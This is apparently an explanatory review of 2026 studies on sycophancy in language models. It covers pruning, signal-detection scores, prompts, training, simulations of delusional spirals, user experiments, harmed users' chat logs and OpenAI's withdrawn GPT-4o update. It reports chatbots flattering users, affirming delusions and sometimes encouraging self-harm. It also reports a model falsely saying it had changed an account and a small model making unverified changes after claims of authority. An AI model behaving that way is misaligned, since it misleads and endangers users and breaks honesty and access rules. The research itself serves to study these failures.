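Some of Sonnet 5's compliance may have been reasonable. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time on ten-option questions and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine options, which gives its suggestion a likelihood ratio of 81. An advisor with a credence of 0.90 in its own answer and 0.05 in the suggested one should switch, because its credence in the suggested option rises to 0.81. If it had started with 0.99 and 0.005, that credence would reach only 0.29, and it should keep its answer. A fairly unsure model can therefore be right to follow a reliable source even when the source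 is wrong. Sonnet 5's adoption of 78% of the suggestions from a user who gave no support for them, including at least 56% of the wrong ones, is harder to excuse.

The difference between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 could come from how firmly each model sticks to its answers. To rule this out, the researchers compared each model with itself, before and after standard remedies for sycophancy. They used two system prompts that mentioned only the user and, for two open models, activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity. The more a remedy reduced adoption of the user's suggestions, the more it reduced adoption of the credible source's (correlation of 0.87 for the large models and 0.90 for the open ones).

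These remedies can also make a model less accurate. One prompt, an instruction to avoid being overly agreeable, cut the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B yielded to users on new questions from 57% to 22%, but the model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 62% to 37%. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the same prompt reduced yielding only from 51% to 48%.

### Removing a thousand weights

The two behaviors could rise and fall together without sharing a mechanism. Shapira and colleagues tested for a shared mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by setting 1,000 of each model's billions of weights to zero. They chose weights whose removal should make sycophantic replies less likely, and spared those that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. None of the examples used to choose the weights involved an outside source.

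On new questions, yielding to the user fell from 57% to 38% in Llama and from 51% to 29% in Qwen. Most scores for knowledge, reading and programming changed little. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect on how often the models yielded.

The pruned models also responded less to reliable sources. When such a source gave Llama the right answer to a question it had got wrong, pruning reduced the shift in log-odds toward that answer from 6.1 to 2.9. The shift toward a user's wrong answer fell less, from 5.6 to 3.6. In Qwen, the shift toward a user's wrong answer fell more, from 16.4 to 9.4, while the shift toward a reliable source's right answer fell from 24.9 to 18.7.

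Finally, the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original selection. By comparison, repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, and a selection based on recalling facts gave about 1%. Deferring to users and learning from good sources therefore use some of the same weights in these small models, but most of the selected weights differ, so it may be possible to separate the two. Pruning did not consistently reduce flattery of users' work or excessive validation of their views, so those problems may need a different remedy.

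### Measuring discrimination separately from reluctance

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models adopt right and wrong suggestions separately, because a combined rate can't show how well a model tells them apart. It tested seven models on questions that each model answered consistently. A simulated user pushed for a wrong answer when the model's answer was right, and for the right answer when it was wrong. The user gave no arguments, but disagreed, claimed expertise, cited a textbook without saying what was in it, or repeated themselves.

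The analysis uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. Let H be the share of conversations in which the model concedes to a user who is right, and F the share in which it concedes to a user who is wrong. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first measure, d′, is discrimination: how much more readily the model concedes to users who are right. The second, c, is reluctance: it is negative for a model that concedes easily and positive for one that rarely does. Three imaginary advisors show the difference:

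| Advisor | Concedes when user is right | Concedes when user is wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Reluctant | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Discerning | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |

The reluctant advisor is no better than the agreeable one at telling valid corrections from mistaken ones, and it misses half of the valid ones. A test that uses only mistaken users would still give it the same score as the discerning advisor.

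When users claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna Pro conceded to 5% of those who were wrong and 56% of those who were right. When users repeated themselves up to five times, it conceded to 21% of those who were wrong and 83% of those who were right. Its d′, a measure of how well it distinguished right users from wrong ones, was 1.7 in both cases, so the only difference was that repetition made it more likely to concede. A Bayesian would barely update the first time a user repeated an answer, and even less after that.

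Both GPT-6 models had a discrimination score (d′) between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and the three Ministral models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B conceded to nearly everyone, right or wrong, so the study could not estimate its discrimination reliably. Llama has far more parameters than any of the Ministral models, so size alone does not explain which models concede.

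### Textbooks that the model cannot open

Citations made five of the seven models readier to concede than plain disagreement did, and made four of them worse at discriminating. The first two columns of figures below give concessions to wrong users and then to right ones:

| Model | Plain disagreement | Citation | d′, plain disagreement | d′, citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4%, 46% | 14%, 67% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
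| Ministral 14B | 53%, 83% | 78%, 86% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 56%, 84% | 81%, 91% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55%, 79% | 97%, 93% | 0.7 | −0.5 |

The experiment should have made citations helpful. Users who were right cited real textbooks, and users who were wrong cited invented ones, so a model that recognized the real titles had an extra clue. DeepSeek and the three Ministral models still did worse with citations than without them. (DeepSeek's negative d′ is within the margin of error of zero.)

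Stronger wording had little effect, though the GPT-6 models conceded less often to more forceful statements. A model was nearly always most likely to concede at the first challenge. This differs from the usual picture of a user gradually wearing a model down.

A positive d′ does not prove that a model can recognize a good objection. Models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so a push of constant size, like the one Guo and colleagues measured, would overturn more wrong answers than right ones. A Bayesian who knew nothing about the user would show the same pattern. Part of the GPT-6 models' advantage may therefore come from confidence that better separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Basta and colleagues note that the questions in the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

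### Requests to change an account

Basta and colleagues also tested whether models that give up correct answers will break rules under similar pressure. Each model acted as a customer-support agent that was allowed to change an account's email address only if the system reported that the user had passed verification. Simulated users then claimed authority, cited sources, said others agreed with them, or repeated the request.

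In 960 conversations each, DeepSeek, Llama, Ministral 14B and both GPT-6 models never made the change without valid verification. They carried out at least 98% of the verified requests, so they were not refusing everything. Llama's result is striking because it had abandoned at least 96% of its correct answers on quiz questions.

The two smallest models did worse. In the scenarios that Ministral 3B had handled correctly without pressure, it acted without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those followed a claim of authority. Ministral 8B rarely made forbidden changes, but it refused half of the verified requests. For another fifth of them, it told the user it had changed the address when it had not.

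This supports fixed rules for dangerous actions. The agent didn't have to judge whether the user was honest, because the policy specified one fact to check and the system supplied it. But the study covers only one kind of request, and for many decisions that a hospital's advisor faces, the system supplies no such fact.

### Telling a model to revise only on evidence

Developers might try to get the same firmness in conversation with a better prompt. Basta and colleagues wrote an instruction, called evidence-gated revision, that told the model to recheck its answer when a user insisted, claimed expertise or appealed to popularity. The model was to change its answer only if rechecking or a specific argument supported the change, and to ask for a reason if the user gave none.

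The researchers tested the instruction on three models. When users claimed expertise, it reduced how often GPT-6 Luna conceded to those who were wrong from 7% to 1%, but it also reduced concessions to those who were right from 61% to 32%. If both errors are equally bad, the instruction helps only when fewer than about 17% of the users who object are right. That may be true of users who deny climate change, but probably not of nurses correcting a drug record.

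Llama changed the most. Its rate of conceding to users who claimed expertise fell from 97% to 11% when the users were wrong, and from 99% to 38% when they were right. Its d′ was higher than under either the ordinary prompt or a simple warning against agreeing, but only when users cited textbooks. Part of that gain arose because Llama had previously conceded to almost everyone, so it could hardly distinguish users who were right from those who were wrong. Ministral 3B hardly changed.

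The test probably exaggerates the instruction's downside. The simulated user gave no reasons, whether right or wrong, and never replied when a model asked for them. In a real conversation, a user who was right could often have explained why. Even so, the instruction mostly made models more reluctant to accept what users told them.

### Separating claims from passages

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, tried to reduce both errors inside the model. Their test, CoPE-Bench, presents each question in six versions: alone, with a right claim by the user, with a wrong claim by the user, with a passage that agrees with the model's answer, with a passage that conflicts with it, and with both a wrong claim and a conflicting passage. The test counts the passage's answer as correct in every version that includes one.

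Their method, SPAE, first has the model quote the parts of the prompt that contain pressure from the user and the parts that contain relevant information. As the model answers, SPAE reduces its attention to the first and increases its attention to the second. On Qwen 3.5 9B, the results were:

| Method | Follows the user's wrong claim | Follows a conflicting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 25% | 51% |
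| Filter the prompt before answering | 9% | 31% |
| Give the context more influence on each word | 43% | 54% |
| SPAE | 6% | 60% |
| SPAE's adjustments on random words | 30% | 42% |

Filtering the prompt made the model harder to mislead but lost information, while strengthening the context made it easier to mislead. SPAE improved both figures, and the test on random words shows that the benefit came from picking the right words. SPAE also balanced the two errors best on all five models tested, which had 4 to 27 billion parameters. Completely erasing the user's influence reduced accuracy from 97% to 93% when the user was right.

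SPAE's success depends on treating passages as evidence and users' claims as pressure, which this test is designed to reward. In the conflicting passages, the researchers replaced the true answers with false ones. SPAE might therefore make an advisor more likely to follow a forged article. The advisor might also discount a nurse who has just heard about a drug recall, unless she pastes in the notice.

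### Statistics that cannot be true

Giving passages more influence is risky if the model doesn't check them. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (June 2026), Pradhan and Goley put a source with impossible statistics into a workplace discussion among four sources. In one case, an analyst reported a customer retention rate from a sample of 2,400 with a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide. For a rate near 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide.

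All six models spotted this flaw at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim alone. Flaws that required more specialist knowledge were harder to spot. But when the models had to produce a single estimate in the discussion, they mostly gave the analyst credit for the false precision. Across the three subjects tested, adding impossible statistics to a description of the analyst's method increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

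Sometimes a model noticed the problem and followed the source anyway. On the retention question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the statistic in 29% of its reasoning traces but still endorsed the source in about half of those. A model that can check evidence may therefore still fail to use that check when weighing it.

Pradhan and Goley tried prompts that asked for such checks, and concluded that these make models more skeptical in general instead of more selective. For some models, though, their figures look like partial discrimination. They score a source's influence from 0, if the model ignores it in favor of the other sources, to 1, if the model adopts the source's figure. When a prompt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to verify the statistics, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.43, while that of valid ones fell only from 0.68 to 0.63. With a more detailed checklist, GPT-5.4's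 scores fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. But when Sonnet 4.5 was asked to verify the statistics, the influence of valid ones fell about as much as that of impossible ones. All these models have since had successors.

### Training a model to resist and to accept

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) used a test called DuET-PD to study both errors, abandoning a right answer and keeping a wrong one, over three rounds of persuasion. They sent the model messages supporting a wrong answer if its first answer was right, and messages supporting the right answer if its first answer was wrong. Some messages appealed to logic, evidence or experts, some appealed to emotion, and some just repeated the claim.

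On knowledge questions, GPT-4o abandoned 51% of its right answers and corrected 85% of its wrong ones. GPT-4o mini abandoned 71% and corrected 96%. Basta and colleagues' formula gives a d′ of about 1.0 for GPT-4o and 1.2 for the smaller model. GPT-4o resisted persuasion more, but there is no sign that it was better at telling good persuasion from bad. Llama 3.1 8B changed 97% of its right answers and 99% of its wrong ones.

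Tan and colleagues then trained Llama on pairs of replies, rewarding the better reply in each pair. One version of the training taught it only to refute misleading messages, while a second, called Holistic DPO, also taught it to accept correct ones. On safety questions, Holistic DPO raised Llama's accuracy after misleading persuasion from 4% to 77%.

A model that had learned never to change its answer could also produce that figure. However, Tan and colleagues report that balanced training improved both resistance to misinformation and openness to correction, unlike prompting or training only to resist. This is the best evidence here that training can make a model better at distinguishing valid corrections from misinformation, as well as more reluctant to change its answer. The evidence comes from one small model, tested on new questions from the two collections that supplied its training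 data.

Nobody has published a comparable test of the largest models before and after training. Claude Opus 5's low adoption rates are consistent with reluctance to adopt suggestions, but without separate figures for right and wrong suggestions, its d′ (how well it distinguishes the two) is unknown. The GPT-6 models distinguish them better than the other models in Basta and colleagues' study, which could be due to training on disagreements or to having more knowledge.

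Another weakness of balanced training is that it uses the answer key to label good replies, so it rewards a model for rejecting any false claim, even one with excellent support. Shapira and colleagues recommend judging updates by the support available at the time. A developer could do this by stating how reliable each source is and rewarding the model for moving its credence by the amount Bayes' rule requires. The model would then get the most reward for not moving its credence in response to a source no better than chance, whether or not the source's suggestion was right. None of these studies tried this.

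## Evidence from the people who take the advice

An advisor that weighs its users' claims correctly can still mislead them, because it also chooses what to tell them. The effect of that choice depends on how users respond. Researchers have studied this in simulations of users, experiments with volunteers and records of real conversations.

### Misleading a rational user with true statements

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe. The user starts with a credence of 0.5 in each possibility, and every round of conversation has four steps:

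1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her credences. If her credence in danger is 0.7, she has a 70% chance of saying that vaccines are dangerous.
2. The chatbot privately receives two facts, such as the result of a new study and a news story about a child's reaction to a flu shot. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
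3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, it says whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, true or not. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

A naive user assumes the chatbot always picks at random, so she gives each alarming report a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in favor of danger. If she hears 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones, her credence in danger rises from 0.5 to above 0.99. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of π.

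With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), fewer than 1% of conversations ended in a spiral. With a fully sycophantic one (π = 1), half did, because the chatbot reinforced whichever opinion the user expressed first. Even π = 0.1 made spirals significantly more common. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every value of π above zero. Sycophancy therefore did more harm than false statements alone.

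Chandra and colleagues then limited the chatbot to true statements. Spirals became rarer but still increased with sycophancy (π). When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a fully sycophantic chatbot can support her with a true fact unless both of its facts are reassuring, which happens 36% of the time. She hears an alarming truth the other 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. Once her credence that vaccines are dangerous passes about 0.71, the sycophantic chatbot's true reports push her further toward that false belief on average. These settings imply that about 15% of such conversations would eventually end in a spiral, compared with 0.8% for an impartial chatbot. A later mathematical model, in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), also has a threshold beyond which sycophantic feedback amplifies what the user already thought.

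This does not depend on the chatbot's own credences. It could have a coherent credence of 0.99 that vaccines are safe and still report one alarming truth after another. Bayes' rule determines what an advisor should believe after learning two facts, but not which of them it should pass on. A developer who wants a Bayesian advisor therefore needs a separate standard for reporting. In this model, reporting both facts every time would solve the problem. A real advisor knows too many facts to report them all, but it can state its overall credence along with the facts it selects, so that a user who hears about one severe reaction also hears that the advisor still considers the vaccine safe.

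### When the user knows about the flattery

The researchers also simulated an informed user, who knows how the chatbot works but not the value of π. She first considers all values equally likely, then learns about π and the vaccines together.

Suppose she knew that the chatbot was truthful but fully sycophantic. After she said that vaccines were dangerous, an alarming report would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3, in favor of danger. A reassuring report would have a ratio of 0.36/0.16, or 2.25, in favor of safety, because the chatbot would send one only if it had nothing alarming to report.

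Informed users spiraled much less often than naive ones. Spirals were still significantly more common with a chatbot that could invent facts than with an impartial one when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of π, users noticed the flattery and stopped believing the chatbot. The truthful chatbot misled informed users more than the one that could invent facts did, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

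This effect is limited for a Bayesian whose model of the chatbot is correct. If she starts at 0.5, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the values of π she considers possible. The large effects therefore occur only in users whose model of the chatbot is wrong, which is another case of misspecification. Chandra and colleagues argue that small increases still matter, because 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

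The simulation proves that flattery can produce false confidence in someone who reasons without error. It can't show how often this happens, because the simulated user thinks about one yes-or-no question for 100 rounds and never consults anyone else.

### Discovering a rule with a chatbot's help

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a related result and test it on people. In the proof, a user tells a chatbot her current hypothesis, and the chatbot produces examples as if that hypothesis were true. She mistakes them for a fair sample of the world. Suppose many users each have a credence of 0.6 in hypothesis A and 0.4 in B. About 60% of them will name A, the rest will name B, and each will see examples that fit the hypothesis they named. Their average credence in A stays at 0.6 whichever hypothesis is true, but about 60% of users eventually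 become nearly certain of A and about 40% become nearly certain of B.

In the experiment, 557 people recruited online played a version of a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. A third version took sequences from a fixed list of random even numbers, and the default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

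| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With a fifth version, which praised participants but had no instructions about sequences, 11.8% found the rule. The discovery rates cover the 504 people who gave a final guess.

The clearest result is that people who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between the confirming and disconfirming versions. Batista and Griffiths report that the default and confirming versions were statistically equivalent, but their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, which is more than either version's discovery rate. Missing data may have affected the confidence figures, since 16% of the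 random group gave no final rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group.

Examples that contradicted people's guesses helped them less than random examples did. The sequence 2-8-14 refutes "increases by 2" but still fits "increasing even numbers", while a random list of even numbers can refute both. An advisor that always argues against the user is therefore a poor substitute for one that presents representative evidence. The experiment tested only the choice of examples in a short, abstract game. No version of the chatbot defended an opinion of its own, so the results don't show how people respond to a stubborn advisor.

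### Advice that flatters but still informs

A much larger experiment found that sycophantic advice can still pull people away from their first inclination. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,510 American adults make ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

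The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet talking to it narrowed the gap between the decisions of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with deciding alone. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to widen that gap. The more sycophantic chatbot, with 77% supporting considerations, had no detectable effect on it.

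Two groups can agree on a bad choice, so moving closer together isn't always an improvement. But on tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect flattery and correct for it. Suppose the evidence supports putting $50 out of $100 into a stock fund, and a chatbot tells a user who is leaning toward stocks to invest $60. If she expects it to exaggerate by $10, she will invest $50. If a new version exaggerates by $25 and tells her to invest $75, she will still subtract only $10 and invest $65. This would explain why extra sycophancy weakened the effect, and why people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than others did. But frequent users may differ from other people in many ways, so that comparison is weak evidence.

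If users make this correction, they will misread an honest advisor at first. The user who subtracts $10 from accurate advice to invest $50 will invest only $40. A developer who makes an advisor less sycophantic should therefore tell users, so that they stop discounting its advice.

These results fit the simulation better than they seem to. Users who correct for flattery resemble Chandra and colleagues' informed user, who was rarely deluded. The experiment also used short conversations about single decisions, so it can't rule out harm to someone who discusses the same belief for weeks.

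### Whether people want an advisor that disagrees

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested an "objective" version of GPT-5.4-mini, instructed to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. When simulated users repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, its accuracy was 82%, compared with 60% for the unmodified model and 9% for a strongly sycophantic version. These figures don't show whether it would accept valid corrections, so it may also have been stubborn.

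Then 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should be standard, and 198 others got feedback on emails they had written. Each person used one of the three versions above or a mildly sycophantic one. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although it was instructed to be respectful. They also trusted it less than the unmodified model. Opinions changed about as often with every version, but the objective version was more likely than the unmodified one to leave people less confident. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

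Each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a modest benefit. It is also unclear whether lower confidence was an improvement, because the policy questions had no agreed answers. The objective version is the closest of these systems to an advisor that changes its views only in response to evidence, but nobody checked whether its updates followed Bayes' rule.

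In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal problem with sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

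In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they were not significantly more certain of their views. A test of their beliefs alone would have missed this harm.

By contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The results may differ because the studies used different baselines. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot made more flattering with an ordinary one that already flattered people, while Ibrahim and colleagues removed affirming language from their neutral chatbot. Naveed and Fain also found that a model made more flattering earned no better ratings than the unmodified one. People seem to like roughly the amount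 of affirmation that current models provide, so a developer who reduces it may get lower ratings even if the advice improves.

### How people learn whether to trust an AI

Users also have to judge how reliable the advisor is, which is the reverse of the advisor's problem with r. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for three tasks in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions. On each question, participants chose whether to let the AI answer, saw the correct answer and then estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

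To calculate what Bayes' rule required, the researchers asked participants how far one right or one wrong answer would move their estimate. Suppose someone starts at 60% and gives that estimate as much weight as four observed answers. One right answer should raise it to 68%. On average, participants moved about half as far as they should have, which would take this person to only 64%. Fewer than half of the trials passed the strictest checks on the participants' predictions, but looser checks gave similar results. The shortfall could also arise because people overestimated how much one answer would move them.

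Trust carried over between tasks. A participant whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next about three points higher. A Bayesian who thinks that a system good at one task tends to be good at others should carry some trust over, though Biswas and colleagues treat the carryover as a departure from rationality. It was a mistake here only because the researchers had set the accuracy of each task separately.

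Participants let the AI answer more often when they believed it was accurate, whether or not it was. Someone who has seen an advisor do well on pictures may therefore trust its answers about grammar too much. An advisor could help by reporting its reliability on each subject separately. Participants saw the right answer immediately, but users of real advisors often don't, so mistaken trust may last longer outside the laboratory.

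### Chat logs from people who came to harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some participants answered a survey, some came through the Human Line Project, a support organization for people with such experiences, and some were referred by journalists. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to parse or showed no evidence of delusions.

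The researchers had a language model sort the messages using 28 labels. On a sample of 560 that they also labeled themselves, the model agreed with the human majority 78% of the time. By this method, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. However, the first figure includes messages that summarized what the user had said, which a good listener would also do. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and one of the 19 people died by suicide. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%.

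These logs show that chatbots affirmed delusions during real crises, but not how common such crises are, because the researchers chose people who had been through one. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the chatbots were more sycophantic here than in ordinary conversations. The logs also don't establish what came first. For instance, conversations lasted more than twice as long after romantic messages, but people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to write such messages. Finally, the chatbots' credences can't be determined from the logs.

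Chandra and colleagues cite two real counterparts to the simulation's informed user, both covered by *The New York Times*, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

About 81% of the chats in those logs were with GPT-4o. OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to that model on 25 April 2025, changed the model's instructions two days later to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

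OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. In its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to block releases over behavior problems even when user tests look good.

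The episode is strong evidence that users' approval in a short trial can fail to reveal sycophancy. It is weaker evidence that people want more flattery, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the test users may have liked those changes. OpenAI's account contains no measurements of how the update affected people's beliefs or decisions. The company could have measured this by asking test users factual questions before and after their conversations and checking whether their answers became more accurate.
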